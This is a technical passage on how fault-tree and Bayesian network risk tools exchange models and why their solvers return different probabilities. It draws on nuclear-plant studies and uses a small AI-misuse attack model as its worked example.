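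A format can remain undocumented even inside the organisation that maintains the software, as happened with SAPHIRE. Idaho National Laboratory had extracted SAPHIRE's solver as a separate program, SAPHSOLVE, so that users could run large calculations on another computer. To use it alone, they needed to know what its input files had to contain. *Refining Processing Engines from SAPHIRE* (Aras, Farag and colleagues, 2023) describes the project as a series of discoveries about undocumented features, including details of the input and output formats. The NRC's manual for moving data between SAPHIRE projects describes a different format, for versions 6 and 7.

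The input is a JSON file with a header followed by lists of gates, fault trees, event tree paths and events. Most entries refer to each other by number instead of by name. The header must state how many events the file contains, including some the analyst never drew. For the attack model the count is nine: the five basic events, one event that stands for the whole fault tree, and three built-in events called `<TRUE>`, `<FALSE>` and `<PASS>`. For a few fields, Aras and colleagues could give only a fixed value to enter and a note that the use is still to be determined. A programmer writing a converter before 2023 would have had to work all this out from examples.

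This format suits an auditor better than Open-PSA does in one respect. The file contains the solver's settings as well as the model, so an auditor doesn't have to ask the developer for those settings. It records the cutoffs for fault trees and event trees, the largest cut set to keep, and the method for turning cut sets into a probability. The output file repeats the cutoffs.

*Diagnostics and Strategic Plan for Advancing the SAPHIRE Engine* (Aras, Wood and colleagues, 2023) compared the SAPHIRE solver with SCRAM on an artificial fault tree with 310 basic events. With a limit of 20 events per cut set, the SAPHIRE solver found 761,472 cut sets in almost 17 hours. SCRAM found 761,712. Both gave the same probability to five digits, 1.3388 × 10⁻¹¹. The size limit may explain the 240 missing cut sets, though the paper doesn't say so. With a limit of 16, the SAPHIRE solver found only 11,490 cut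 sets, about 1.5% of SCRAM's total, and still gave the same five digits. In this tree, the cut sets with the fewest events determine the probability to five digits, so two programs could agree on the probability while disagreeing about most of the other cut sets.

### What current tools support

Aras and Diaconeasa gave the most negative recent assessment in August 2025, when they rated several aspects of two solvers, SAPHSOLVE and a version of SCRAM. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 indicates the greatest need for improvement, they gave model exchange a 4. They concluded that a framework for exchanging models between various tools was "currently not feasible". They knew of earlier work on exchange between SAPHIRE and CAFTA, including a 2023 case study, but considered the field to be in its infancy.

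This rating is too harsh by their own criteria if it means that nobody can move a model. A rating of 3 requires only that tools can exchange fault trees with AND and OR gates, and that someone has tested the result in one solver. The German and Korean conversions went further. The rating is easier to defend as a judgement on general frameworks, since each of those conversions served one pair of programs and left some manual work. To earn a 1, a framework would have to handle real models with linked event trees and common cause failures, pass tests in at least two solvers, and undergo independent peer review. No published converter clearly meets that standard.

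Aras and Diaconeasa are also trying to close the gap. The American Nuclear Society lists a June 2025 conference paper by them and several colleagues on a converter from SAPHIRE to Open-PSA. By August 2025, OpenPRA had published a Python conversion utility and automated benchmarks that run SCRAM, XFTA, SAPHSOLVE and FTREX, a solver that analysts often use with CAFTA. OpenPRA has its own JSON format, but its *Technical Elements Documentation* describes a function that exports a model as Open-PSA XML.

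The commercial program Ansys medini analyze can export fault trees to Open-PSA. According to Ansys' *Exchange with 3rd Party FTA Tools*, the export is experimental and users have to switch it on in the preferences. The guide describes no way to import an Open-PSA file. It describes both import and export for CAFTA, but these need a software library that comes only with the paid version of CAFTA, so an auditor without a CAFTA licence could not use them.

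The CAFTA import also shows how a converter can change a model. If medini analyze finds no probability for a basic event, or doesn't support the way CAFTA calculates it, it sets the probability to 1 and shows a warning. For event A1 in the attack model, this would raise the result from 0.30368 to 0.488. A default of 1 is at least cautious, and someone may notice the high result, whereas a default of 0 would hide a risk. The import also turns a priority-AND gate, whose inputs must occur in a certain order, into an ordinary AND gate with a label. If two independent events each have probability 0.2 and are equally likely to occur in either order, this doubles the gate's probability from 0.02 to 0.04.

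In *A Study on Model Exchange Between RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE PSA codes*, an abstract from South Africa's National Nuclear Regulator, Thabethe and Nevhorwa write that most tools still rely on proprietary formats. They propose developing a way to convert complete RiskSpectrum models for SAPHIRE, because few solutions exist. The German team had already automated much of this conversion in 2023, so the South African regulator may repeat work that a shared tool would have made unnecessary.

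### Why adoption has been slow

One possible explanation is that vendors gain from keeping their customers' models in their own formats. *Identification and Assessment of Current and Developing PRA Technologies for Risk-Informed-Decision-Making (RIDM)* (Shen, Bensi and Modarres, 2022) draws on published sources and a survey of risk analysts that received 52 replies to 431 invitations. Its tables describe the platform that includes CAFTA as compatible only with other tools from the same institute, which gives this explanation some support. But Scandpower wrote the Brunsbüttel translator for its own product, which is hard to explain by lock-in alone. Ansys also offers export but not import for Open-PSA, whereas a vendor that wanted to capture customers would offer import without export. Commercial motives remain possible, but there is little direct evidence for them.

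The evidence is much better that features specific to one program make models harder to move. Exchange events, house events, recovery rules and logic loops account for much of the manual work in the published conversions. A common format doesn't remove this work. If SAPHIRE has no exchange events, someone has to rewrite them whether the model comes through Open-PSA or directly from RiskSpectrum.

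The third explanation is a lack of maintenance, which Epstein and colleagues anticipated when they included the format's upkeep in their missing 15%. The text of the specification has not changed since 2017, and SCRAM's original repository went unmaintained. It is unclear how much this slowed adoption and how much it resulted from slow adoption, since people rarely maintain software that few others use.

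The number of converters needed may explain as much as any of these. *A Short History of Open PSA* (2010) describes the intended arrangement, in which every modelling program writes the standard format and every solver reads it. For six programs, this takes six exporters and six importers, or 12 pieces of software, while direct conversion between every pair in both directions takes 30. For two programs, however, the standard takes four pieces and direct conversion takes two. Most of the published conversions were between two programs. Kim and colleagues needed CAFTA models because a foreign owner or regulator might require them, as with a planned reactor at Dukovany in the Czech Republic. For a company in that position, a direct converter takes less work, and the common format saves work only once many others have adopted it.

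Japan's nuclear regulator could change this. According to Trull and colleagues, it wants operators to show that their results are adequate by comparing them with results from other programs. An operator that has to make such comparisons regularly has a reason to keep its model portable.

AI developers have one advantage over nuclear operators because they don't have decades of old models full of features specific to one program. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that a fault tree built from AND and OR gates with plain probabilities, like the attack model, should be easy to move. Difficulties would begin with recovery rules, time-dependent failures and dependent events, so a developer who needs these would do well to try the model in a second program while it is still small.

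## Why do fault-tree solvers disagree about the same model?

A second program may read a fault tree correctly and still return a different probability. Many solvers only estimate the probability from the minimal cut sets, and there is more than one way to do this. For the five-event attack model at p = 0.2, the exact probability is 0.30368, while the two usual estimates are 0.36 and 0.3205.

### Estimating from the cut sets

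The rare-event approximation adds the probabilities of the cut sets. The attack model has one cut set with probability p (the insider) and four with probability p² (an exploit and a route of access), so the sum is p + 4p². This counts some attacks more than once. For example, if the attacker buys an exploit and gets in both by phishing and with bought credentials, two cut sets have occurred, so the sum counts the attack twice.

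The min-cut upper bound, which dates from the 1960s, starts from the chance that no cut set occurs. It multiplies the complements of the cut sets together and subtracts the product from one:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − p²)⁴

This would be exact if the cut sets were independent, but several of them share events. Once the attacker has an exploit from an AI model (A1), both cut sets that contain A1 become more likely, so they tend to occur together. The chance that at least one cut set occurs is therefore lower than the formula gives. As long as the list of cut sets is complete and the tree has no NOT gates, the exact answer is at most the upper bound, which is at most the sum.

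| p | Sum of cut sets | Upper bound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010400 | 0.010396 | 0.010392 |
| 0.2 | 0.360 | 0.3205 | 0.3037 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.842 | 0.781 |

At p = 0.01, both errors are below 0.1%. At p = 0.2, the sum is 18.5% too high and the upper bound is 5.5% too high. At p = 0.5, the sum exceeds 1, so it can't be a probability.

The upper bound loses its advantage over the sum when every cut set contains the same unlikely event. Suppose the company must first become a target, with probability 0.001, and the analyst joins this event to the rest of the tree with an AND gate. The exact answer is now 0.00030368. The sum is 0.00036 and the upper bound is 0.00035996, so both are again about 18.5% too high. The upper bound corrects for overlap by multiplying cut-set probabilities, and those products are now tiny. A solver can avoid the problem by taking the shared event out first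 and multiplying the result by 0.001 at the end.

### Building a binary decision diagram

A binary decision diagram gives the exact probability by settling one event at a time. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, call this pivotal decomposition. For the attack model, the diagram has five nodes:

1. C: if the insider acts, the attack succeeds. If not, go to A1.
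2. A1: if the attacker gets an exploit from an AI model, go to B1. If not, go to A2.
3. A2: if the attacker buys an exploit, go to B1. If not, the attack fails.
4. B1: if phishing works, the attack succeeds. If not, go to B2.
5. B2: if bought credentials work, the attack succeeds. If not, it fails.

A1 and A2 both lead to the same B1 node, so the program stores the question of access only once. It then calculates from the bottom up. At p = 0.2, the chance of success from each node is:

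- B2: 0.2
- B1: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36
- A2: 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072
- A1: 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.072 = 0.1296
- C: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1296 = 0.30368

Nothing is counted twice, because an attack can follow only one path through the diagram.

The order of the events changes the size of the diagram but not the answer. With the order C, A1, B1, A2, B2, the diagram needs seven nodes instead of five. In a large model, a poor order can use up the computer's memory, while a good one can keep the diagram compact. According to the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* from a 2007 hearing, Steven Epstein showed a diagram whose 37,000 nodes represented a billion cut sets.

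### One formula, two results

Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018), in *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, tested RiskSpectrum on three small fault trees and then on a model of their own nuclear plant at Leibstadt, Switzerland. Their first small tree has the same structure as the attack model, with every probability set to 0.2. They report that the upper bound gave 0.30368 and was exact for this tree at any probability. But their appendix lists the same five cut sets, for which the formula above gives 0.3205.

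The likely explanation is that RiskSpectrum had grouped some events into modules, which are parts of a tree that share no events with the rest. In the attack model, the two exploits form one module and the two routes of access another, each with probability 0.36. Only two cut sets remain, the insider and the pair of modules. They have no events in common, so the upper bound is exact:

1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.36 × 0.36) = 0.30368

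The explanation based on modules is an inference, since Zvoncek and Nusbaumer don't mention them, but their third tree supports it. That tree can't be split into modules because the same maintenance events appear in both halves. RiskSpectrum's upper bound for it was 0.059104, the same value the ordinary formula gives for the listed cut sets.

Programs that use the same named method can therefore return different results. An auditor who knows only that a developer used the min-cut upper bound can't tell whether to expect 0.3205 or 0.3037. SAPHIRE also looks for modules, and Smith, Wood and colleagues (2006) explain in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Technical Reference* that it treats each one as a single item until very late in its search for cut sets. A program that expands the modules before applying the formula should return 0.3205.

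### High probabilities

These approximations suit pumps and valves that rarely fail. But in a model of AI misuse, many basic events are things attackers work hard to bring about, and probabilities of 20% or 50% are common.

*ASTRA 3.0* (Contini and Matuzas, 2009) reports tests of the European Commission's solver on eight fault trees of real systems, giving both the exact probability of the top event and the sum of the cut-set probabilities. The sum was too high for all eight trees, by between 0.1% and 33%. A low top-event probability does not guarantee a small error, because the error depends on how likely the cut sets are to occur together. The sum was 6% too high for a tree with an exact probability of 0.21, but 33% too high for one with an exact probability of only 0.052.

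Overestimating risk is not always cautious, because it can make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose an AI developer stops its model from producing working exploits, so that A1 falls from 0.2 to zero. The exact probability of a successful attack falls from 0.3037 to 0.2576, a reduction of 0.046, while the sum of cut sets falls from 0.36 to 0.28, a reduction of 0.08. The rare-event approximation overstates the risk before the safeguard by 18.5% and the benefit of the safeguard by 74%. Much of the 0.08 reduction comes from removing attacks that the sum had counted twice.

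### Cutoffs

A cutoff lowers the result because the solver discards the least likely cut sets, whereas the rare-event approximation raises it. At p = 0.2, the earlier cutoff of 0.05 leaves only the insider in the attack model, so every method returns 0.2, including a decision diagram built from the shortened list. The "upper bound" is then 34% below the exact answer.

A cutoff can also make a result jump after a small change in the inputs. At p = 0.22, each of the four pairs of events has probability 0.0484, and the solver drops them all. At p = 0.23, each pair has probability 0.0529, and the solver keeps them. The upper bound rises from 0.22 to 0.38, while the exact answer rises only from 0.340 to 0.358. Someone who re-estimated the inputs and saw this jump could easily attribute it to the experts' estimates instead of the cutoff.

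How low the cutoff needs to be depends on the model. Contini and Matuzas solved one tree with 46,188 cut sets and a total probability of 1.68 × 10⁻⁶. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, ASTRA kept 12 cut sets and found 12% of that total. With 10⁻¹⁰ it found 85%, and with 10⁻¹² it found 99.9%. Another tree had more than 20 million cut sets and a total probability of 0.0457. With a cutoff of 0.001, ASTRA kept 37 cut sets and found 81% of the total. The first tree needed a much lower cutoff because most of its probability came from many low-probability cut sets, while most of the second tree's came from a few high-probability ones. An auditor can check whether a cutoff is low enough by lowering it a few times until the result stops changing.

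### Negated and mutually exclusive events

The second small tree that Zvoncek and Nusbaumer tested contains a NOT gate. Its top event occurs if C occurs, if X and A both occur, or if B occurs and X doesn't. Engineers use this structure for "if-then-else" situations. For example, a plant may need four cooling systems after a large pipe break but only one after a small break. If A, B, C and X each have a probability of 0.2, the exact probability of the top event is 0.36.

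By default, RiskSpectrum drops "not X" from the cut sets, which amounts to assuming that X never occurs. Its other setting keeps "not X" and gives it a probability of 0.8.

| Cut sets | Sum | Upper bound | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not X" dropped | 0.44 | 0.3856 | 0.3856 |
| "Not X" kept | 0.40 | 0.3549 | 0.36 |

A decision diagram that starts from the wrong cut sets thus gives a wrong result, even though its calculation is exact. The upper bound with "not X" kept is *below* the exact answer because the formula subtracts something for the overlap between two cut sets that can never occur together, since one requires X and the other requires its absence. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer expected the next release of the solver to stop keeping negated events in the cut sets, which would make this result too high instead of too low. The same two settings would then give different numbers in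 different versions, so an auditor also needs to know the version.

This matters for any AI risk model that uses NOT gates to encode several levels of attacker skill, as Open-PSA files must. In the earlier example, the probability that an attacker is medium-skilled is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. A solver that drops the "not highly skilled" condition would use 0.375. It would also set the probability that an attacker is low-skilled to 1 instead of 0.5, because that level is defined entirely by negated events.

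In the third tree, two redundant systems each fail with probability 0.2, and each spends 5% of the time in planned maintenance. The plant's rules forbid maintaining both at once, so the two maintenance events are mutually exclusive. One system can be in maintenance while the other fails, which contributes 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for each system. For the remaining 90% of the time, when neither is in maintenance, both must fail, which contributes 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. The exact probability that both are unavailable is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.036 = 0.056.

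The versions of the upper bound gave values between 0.0582 and 0.0592. With negated events kept, the decision diagram gave 0.0552 before the analyst declared the two maintenance events mutually exclusive and 0.056 afterwards. Both figures are exact, but for slightly different models, because the first treats the two kinds of maintenance as independent, so they would sometimes coincide. The diagram also gave 0.056 without the declaration when it dropped the negated events, but only because two errors happen to cancel in this tree. An auditor who had only this test would wrongly conclude that the declaration makes no difference.

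### The Leibstadt benchmark

The same issues arise on the success branches of an event tree. The default setting in RiskSpectrum removes combinations of failures that contradict a success, but it gives the success a probability of 1. This causes little error if the system fails once in a thousand times, but much more after a strong earthquake, when the system might fail half the time. The alternative setting estimates the chance of success and multiplies by it.

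Zvoncek and Nusbaumer solved the full Leibstadt model both ways. The first run used the upper bound and gave successes a probability of 1, which was the usual practice. The second used decision diagrams and estimated the chance of success. Both runs used a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴ per year. The core damage frequency was 1.55 × 10⁻⁶ per year in the first run and 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ per year in the second, 33.5% lower. The table gives the main contributions, in events per million years.

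| Cause of core damage | Upper bound, success = 1 | Decision diagram, success estimated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.975 | 0.554 | −43.2% |
| Winds | 0.161 | 0.137 | −14.9% |
| Loss-of-coolant accidents | 0.139 | 0.132 | −5.2% |
| Transients | 0.119 | 0.113 | −5.5% |
| Fires | 0.0486 | 0.0400 | −17.6% |
| All causes | 1.55 | 1.03 | −33.5% |

Earthquakes account for most of the reduction because the model gives equipment a high chance of failing during an earthquake. Loss-of-coolant accidents depend mainly on random component failures, which are rare. For low power and shutdown, the frequency of fuel damage fell by a similar 32.7%, but the largest change was in fires, at 65.8%. The cut sets for those fires contained some human errors and a period of planned maintenance, all with fairly high probabilities.

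The change also affects priorities. Earthquakes made up 63% of the plant's core damage frequency in the first run and 52% in the second. A manager deciding whether to pay for earthquake protection would see a weaker case in the second run, though the plant and its model were the same.

The decision diagrams may not explain the whole 33.5%, because the treatment of successes changed as well. The two effects are hard to separate: in the small tree with the NOT gate, switching from the upper bound to a decision diagram raised the result when "not X" was kept but changed nothing when it was dropped. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer made one plant-level comparison in which only the solution method changed, for a single category of radioactive release, and the frequency fell by 4.7%. This suggests that the treatment of successes could explain much of the larger gap, but one category is too little evidence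 to divide up the 33.5%, especially since that category may not have contained many high probabilities.

The second run wasn't fully exact either. RiskSpectrum builds its diagrams from the list of cut sets instead of the original tree, and the user decides how much of the list to leave to the older method. As Zvoncek and Nusbaumer used the diagrams for more of the list, the core damage frequency kept falling, until the program reached a memory limit at 97.5%. For earthquakes, the memory limit forced them to use a looser setting. The exact figure for this model is therefore probably a little below the reported total of 1.03 per million years. The individual causes in the second run add up to slightly more than that total, 1.07 per million years. The looser setting may be responsible, but Zvoncek and Nusbaumer don't discuss the difference.

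### CAFTA and SAPHIRE

In *Enhancement of Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Vedros, Boring and colleagues (2021) compare how analysts use CAFTA, the US plant operators' usual program, and SAPHIRE, their regulator's. With CAFTA, FTREX produces the cut sets, and another program can then apply recovery rules to them. Most commercial plants join all the accident sequences under one OR gate and solve a single large fault tree. SAPHIRE usually solves each path through an event tree separately and adds up the results.

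The report illustrates the problem of success branches with a small event tree. It has nine basic events, each with probability 0.3, and three paths that count towards the total. The exact total is 0.7095. The default method in such software removes impossible combinations but ignores the chance of success, and gives 0.944. Using a decision diagram on the same cut sets also gives 0.944. If the cut sets include the successes, the upper bound gives 0.757. Only a decision diagram applied to these complete cut sets gives the exact total, and Vedros and colleagues consider that impossible for a full plant model.

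The choice between one large tree and separate paths also affects this example. If the initiating event is certain and the solver applies the upper bound once to all the cut sets behind the 0.944, under a single OR gate, the result is 0.724. If the initiating event instead has probability 0.001 and appears in every cut set, the upper bound is about 0.0011, which would make accidents more frequent than the event that starts them. An operator and a regulator could get quite different numbers from the same logic and formula by each following the usual practice for their own program.

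Vedros and colleagues propose a compromise for large models. The program calculates the chance of success for each path separately and multiplies the path's cut sets by it. They report a total of 0.726 for the example, but a hand calculation gives 0.717. This is closer to the exact answer, so the compromise works slightly better than they say. In their table, they list the chance of success on one path as 0.423, when it should be 0.49 × 0.847 = 0.415. They then treat that factor as a separate event in each cut set, though it is the same event in both. Checking the example with a second solver would have caught this kind of mistake.

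SAPHIRE also lets analysts choose how to treat each branch by setting process flags. According to Lee and Kim, one flag keeps the success logic and makes the result less conservative. Another replaces a whole fault tree with a single event, which can hide a cause shared by two trees and make the result too low. In the single-seller version of the attack model, replacing "exploit" and "access" with two independent events would lower the result from 0.3856 to 0.30368.

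### The dispute over cut sets

Epstein and Rauzy's *Can we trust PRA?* (2005) strongly influenced the modern argument about these methods. They pointed out that almost all event-tree tools relied on cut sets and the rare-event approximation. Decision diagrams were the alternative, but their memory needs had limited them to medium-sized models. Epstein and Rauzy devised heuristics that let the diagrams handle larger ones. At the 2007 hearing, Epstein told the NRC's advisers that Nusbaumer had since solved a very large fault tree of the Leibstadt plant exactly, with no cutoff.

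Wang, Bäckström and Krcal, who develop RiskSpectrum, gave a more moderate answer in *Quantification of MCS with BDD, Accuracy and Inclusion of Success* (2014). They concede that the only advantage of cut sets over decision diagrams is that cut sets can always produce an answer in the time available, but they consider cut sets fully sufficient in most cases. Their program combines the two methods.

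The Leibstadt results give each side some support. For loss-of-coolant accidents, the older approach's estimate was about 5% too high, which is small next to the uncertainty in most failure rates. For earthquakes, its estimate was about 75% higher than the newer approach's. AI misuse models are more like the earthquake case, because many of their events are likely. They are also much smaller than plant models so far, and a decision diagram for a few dozen events is usually easy to build. An AI developer therefore has little reason to accept the approximations that nuclear engineers had to adopt.

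Part of the dispute concerned how analysts build the models. In *What's Wrong with the Fault-Tree Linking Approach for Complex PRA Models?*, Epstein and Wakefield (2011) compare small event trees linked to large fault trees with large event trees linked to small fault trees. They say the choice depends mainly on history, such as which method a plant's first analysts used, or on economics, such as which method most plants in a merged company use. If so, many of the numerical differences between plants come from decisions made for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

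### What remains after matching the settings

Most of the differences between two solvers disappear when they use the same formula, cutoff and treatment of successes. The older version of ASTRA used the rare-event approximation, and the newer version gives exact results. When Contini and Matuzas added the old approximation to the new version as a test, the two versions agreed on all eight trees. Vedros and colleagues ran a plant model with more than 14,000 basic events on two versions of FTREX, in several configurations. With the same cutoff, every run found 92,163 cut sets and the same core damage frequency. Lee and Kim also used the rare-event approximation in both programs when they found the 0.1% difference between SAPHIRE and AIMS-PSA.

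Lists of cut sets agree well too. ASTRA found as many cut sets as RiskSpectrum in all six trees that Contini and Matuzas compared. It also matched the program Aralia in 11 trees out of 12. Contini and Matuzas describe the agreement as perfect, but for the twelfth tree their table gives 27,788 cut sets for one program and 27,778 for the other, which may be a typing error.

Some of the remaining differences are mistakes. For a tree with five events, the SAPHIRE manual gave an exact probability of 0.000693148, while ASTRA gave 0.000694024. Contini and Matuzas checked by hand and found that the manual was wrong. Both programs gave 0.000705 for the sum of cut sets, so comparing only the approximations would not have revealed the error.

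Solvers can also disagree because one program can represent something that the other's model leaves out. Lee and Kim compared a scenario in which a plant loses outside power and its two emergency generators then fail one after the other. When these were treated as independent events, AIMS-PSA gave 2.05 × 10⁻⁵ and SAPHIRE gave 2.01 × 10⁻⁵. When the order and timing of the failures were included, SAPHIRE gave 4.08 × 10⁻⁶ and a separate calculation in MATLAB gave 4.15 × 10⁻⁶. These results are about five times lower because the second generator gives the operators more time to restore outside power, which changing the cutoff or formula in the static model would not capture.

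The hardest settings to match are the ones nobody reports, such as whether a solver groups events into modules. An auditor can find out with two small tests. On the attack model at p = 0.2, a result of 0.36 points to the rare-event approximation and 0.3205 to the upper bound without modules. A result of 0.3037 could come from an exact method or from the upper bound with modules. To distinguish these two, the second test uses an attack that needs any two of three passwords, each of which the attacker gets with probability 0.2. This tree has no modules to group, because every password appears in two of the three cut sets. An exact solver returns 0.104, the upper bound gives 0.1153 and the rare-event approximation gives 0.12.

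## What do Bayesian network file formats carry, and what do they lose?

Fault-tree solvers give different results mainly because of cut sets, which Bayesian network programs don't use. Any program that solves discrete networks exactly should return 0.30368 for the five-event attack model if it has loaded the right network. Loading can go wrong because there are several file formats, despite researchers' years of attempts to agree on one.

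### Attempts at a common format

According to Microsoft Research's *XML Belief Network File Format*, a proposal for a Bayesian Network Interchange Format (BNIF) evolved from discussions that included a meeting at the 1996 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The makers of several leading programs were involved. The Bayes Net Interchange Format Working Group listed 19 people, including employees of Microsoft, Hugin and Norsys (the maker of Netica), as well as Marek Druzdzel, whose group developed GeNIe.

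Fabio Cozman simplified the proposal into a format called BIF, so that programmers could easily write software to read it. *The Interchange Format for Bayesian Networks* describes a BIF file as plain text, with blocks for the network, its variables and their probability tables. The format covers only discrete variables, and the specification still contains Cozman's questions to colleagues, such as whether to support continuous ones.

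Microsoft proposed its own format, DSC, for Bayesian networks and influence diagrams, which add decisions and the value of each outcome to a network. According to *ProbModelXML* (Arias, Díez and Palacios, 2012), Microsoft later removed DSC's web pages and developed XBN, which was limited to Bayesian networks. XBN uses XML, the same tag notation as Open-PSA. A panel at the 1998 UAI conference had favoured XML as a fresh start, and several participants agreed to post draft formats. Microsoft Research wrote at the time that the aim was now to compare proposals and that a common format might never result. It expected a few well-documented formats, with converters between them, to bring much of the benefit.

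Cozman, Druzdzel and Daniel Garcia wrote XMLBIF, an XML successor to BIF. Weka's *BIFReader* documentation dates version 0.3 to 1998. In *File formats for OpenBayes*, Murphy (2001) knew of only three programs that used it: JavaBayes, GeNIe and Netica. More programs adopted XMLBIF later, but Arias and colleagues still found it too limited. In 2012 they published ProbModelXML as a common language for many kinds of model. They had first named their format after their own program, but changed the name so that it would not seem to belong to one tool.

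### Why programs kept their own formats

The formats that many programs could read stored the least information. Saving a Netica model as XMLBIF would lose any continuous variables, which Netica's own format, DNET, can store. GeNIe's format, XDSL, can also store continuous variables, as well as compact tables for causes that act independently. XDSL has a simple version for the solver and an extended one for the graphical program. Murphy thought a key question was whether a shared format should record how a network looks on screen.

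Commercial lock-in is a weaker explanation, because Norsys published the specification of its format, and both Netica and GeNIe supported XMLBIF by 2001. Modelers probably found it more convenient to save a model in a format that could hold all of it.

Open-source libraries have since made some of these formats more accessible. The R package bnlearn can write BIF files and Hugin's NET files. aGrUM's *XDSL Directory Reference* lists a reader and a writer for GeNIe's format, so an auditor may not need GeNIe to open a developer's XDSL file. BIF is still in use, although the UK National Archives (2022) names no developer or supporter for the format in its registry. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), for example, loads six benchmark networks from BIF files.

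The table compares what six formats can hold. The entries for BIF, XMLBIF, XBN and ProbModelXML come mainly from their specifications, and those for XDSL and DNET mainly from the review by Arias and colleagues. A dash means the feature doesn't appear in these sources.

| | BIF | XMLBIF | XBN | XDSL | DNET | ProbModelXML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete variables | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
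| Continuous distributions | No | No | Planned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equations | No | No | Planned | — | — | Some, such as linear and logistic |
| Compact tables (noisy-OR) | As a free-text note | No | — | Yes | — | Yes |
| Decisions and utilities | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence | No | No | — | — | — | Yes |
| Documentation | Free text | Free text | Descriptions and typed properties | Yes | — | Comments and custom properties |

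Sources disagree about the XMLBIF entry for decisions. Arias and colleagues say that the format holds only Bayesian networks. But the grammar in *Belief and Decision Networks*, the help page of a University of British Columbia program, includes the variable types `decision` and `utility`. The program uses the format for decision networks. An auditor shouldn't assume that every XMLBIF reader accepts these types.

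### The order of the numbers

In the Bayesian network for the attack model, the last variable, `attack`, has three parents: the insider (C), `exploit` and `access`. In XMLBIF it looks like this:

```xml
<VARIABLE TYPE="nature">
  <NAME>attack</NAME>
  <OUTCOME>T</OUTCOME>
  <OUTCOME>F</OUTCOME>
</VARIABLE>
<DEFINITION>
  <FOR>attack</FOR>
  <GIVEN>C</GIVEN>
  <GIVEN>exploit</GIVEN>
  <GIVEN>access</GIVEN>
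  <TABLE>
    1 0   1 0   1 0   1 0
    1 0   0 1   0 1   0 1
  </TABLE>
</DEFINITION>
```

The type `nature` marks an ordinary uncertain variable. The 16 numbers have no labels, so their meaning depends entirely on their position. Each pair gives the probabilities that the attack succeeds (T) and fails (F). The last parent listed, `access`, changes state fastest from one pair to the next, and the first, C, changes slowest. If all three parents also list T before F, the upper line covers the cases in which the insider acts, where the attack always succeeds. The lower line then covers the cases without an insider, where the attack succeeds only with both an exploit and access (the first pair).

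Suppose a program instead assumes that the first parent changes fastest. It then reads the second pair as "no insider, but an exploit and access", and the fourth as "access only". The attack now succeeds if the attacker has access, or if the insider acts and there is an exploit. The calculated probability of success is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.40608, about a third too high. Checking the file's grammar and that each pair adds up to 1 would not catch the mistake, because the file passes both checks. An auditor can catch it by setting the probability that the insider acts to 1. The probability of a successful attack should then rise to 1, but this program would return 0.5904.

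The XMLBIF grammar treats the contents of `TABLE` as plain text and doesn't specify the order of the numbers. A programmer has to learn the order from an example or from other documentation. In the help page's example, a fire alarm depends on tampering and on fire. Fire alone sets it off with probability 0.99 and tampering alone with 0.85. A program that read the parents in the wrong order would swap these two values, and both would still look plausible.

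The order of the states matters too. The table for `exploit`, an OR gate with parents A1 and A2, is `1 0 1 0 1 0 0 1` when every variable lists T first. If an analyst copies this line into a network where every variable lists F first, every pair still adds up to 1, but the OR gate becomes an AND gate. The first pair now means that there is certainly no exploit when neither source delivers, and the attacker gets an exploit only in the last case, when both deliver. The probability of an exploit falls from 0.36 to 0.04, and that of a successful attack from 0.30368 to 0.21152.

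BIF's unlabelled tables use another order, in which the child's state changes slowest. All the probabilities for T come first, followed by all those for F, so the same OR gate is `1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1`. A program that read this line in XMLBIF order would get pairs that add up to 2, 1, 0 and 1. Checking the sums would reveal the error, but Cozman's specification doesn't require probabilities to add up to 1, and it fills missing entries with zeros. Its first example of a table, `0.1 0.9 0.9 0.1`, means the same in both orders, so a programmer who tested only with that example would not notice the mistake.

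BIF also has a safer notation in which each row names the parents' states, as in `(yes, low) 0.850 0.150`. The rows can then come in any order, though the numbers within a row still follow the order of the child's states. XBN similarly gives the position of each parent's state on every row. toulbar2's *UAI and LG formats* explains that the format used in the UAI conference's solver competitions gives variables numbers instead of names, and that the child must come last in a table's list of variables, whereas BIF puts it first.

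### What conversion does to missing features

When the target format lacks a feature, a converter can expand it into something the format does have, approximate it, or drop it.

Expanding a compact table into a full one usually preserves the result. A noisy-OR, for example, is a compact table for causes that act independently. Suppose an exploit from an AI model works against this company with probability 0.9, and one from a market with probability 0.7. A noisy-OR stores these two numbers and a third, the leak, for causes that the risk model leaves out. If the leak is zero and the attacker has both exploits, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97. A converter to XMLBIF has to write out all four cases: 0.97 with both exploits, 0.9 with only the AI model's, 0.7 with only the market's and 0 with neither. With ten sources, the noisy-OR would need 11 numbers and the full table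 1,024 rows.

The expanded table doesn't show whether 0.97 follows from the assumption of independence or whether an expert estimated it directly. The old *Netview file format* had a similar problem because it stored the leak only implicitly, repeating it across a variable's tables to make conversion to another program easier. Its documentation calls this redundant and less than clear.

Equations lose more when they are converted to tables. Suppose a developer assumes that each phishing email succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, so that n emails give access with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.02, a table for 10, 50 and 100 emails contains 0.183, 0.636 and 0.867. These values match the equation until r changes. If better AI-written emails later raise r to 0.03, the developer changes one number, and the equation gives 0.263, 0.782 and 0.952. An auditor who has only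 the table would have to guess the equation to make the same change or to work out the value for 200 emails. The table also hides the assumption of independence, which is a weakness because employees who spot one suspicious email may warn their colleagues about the rest.

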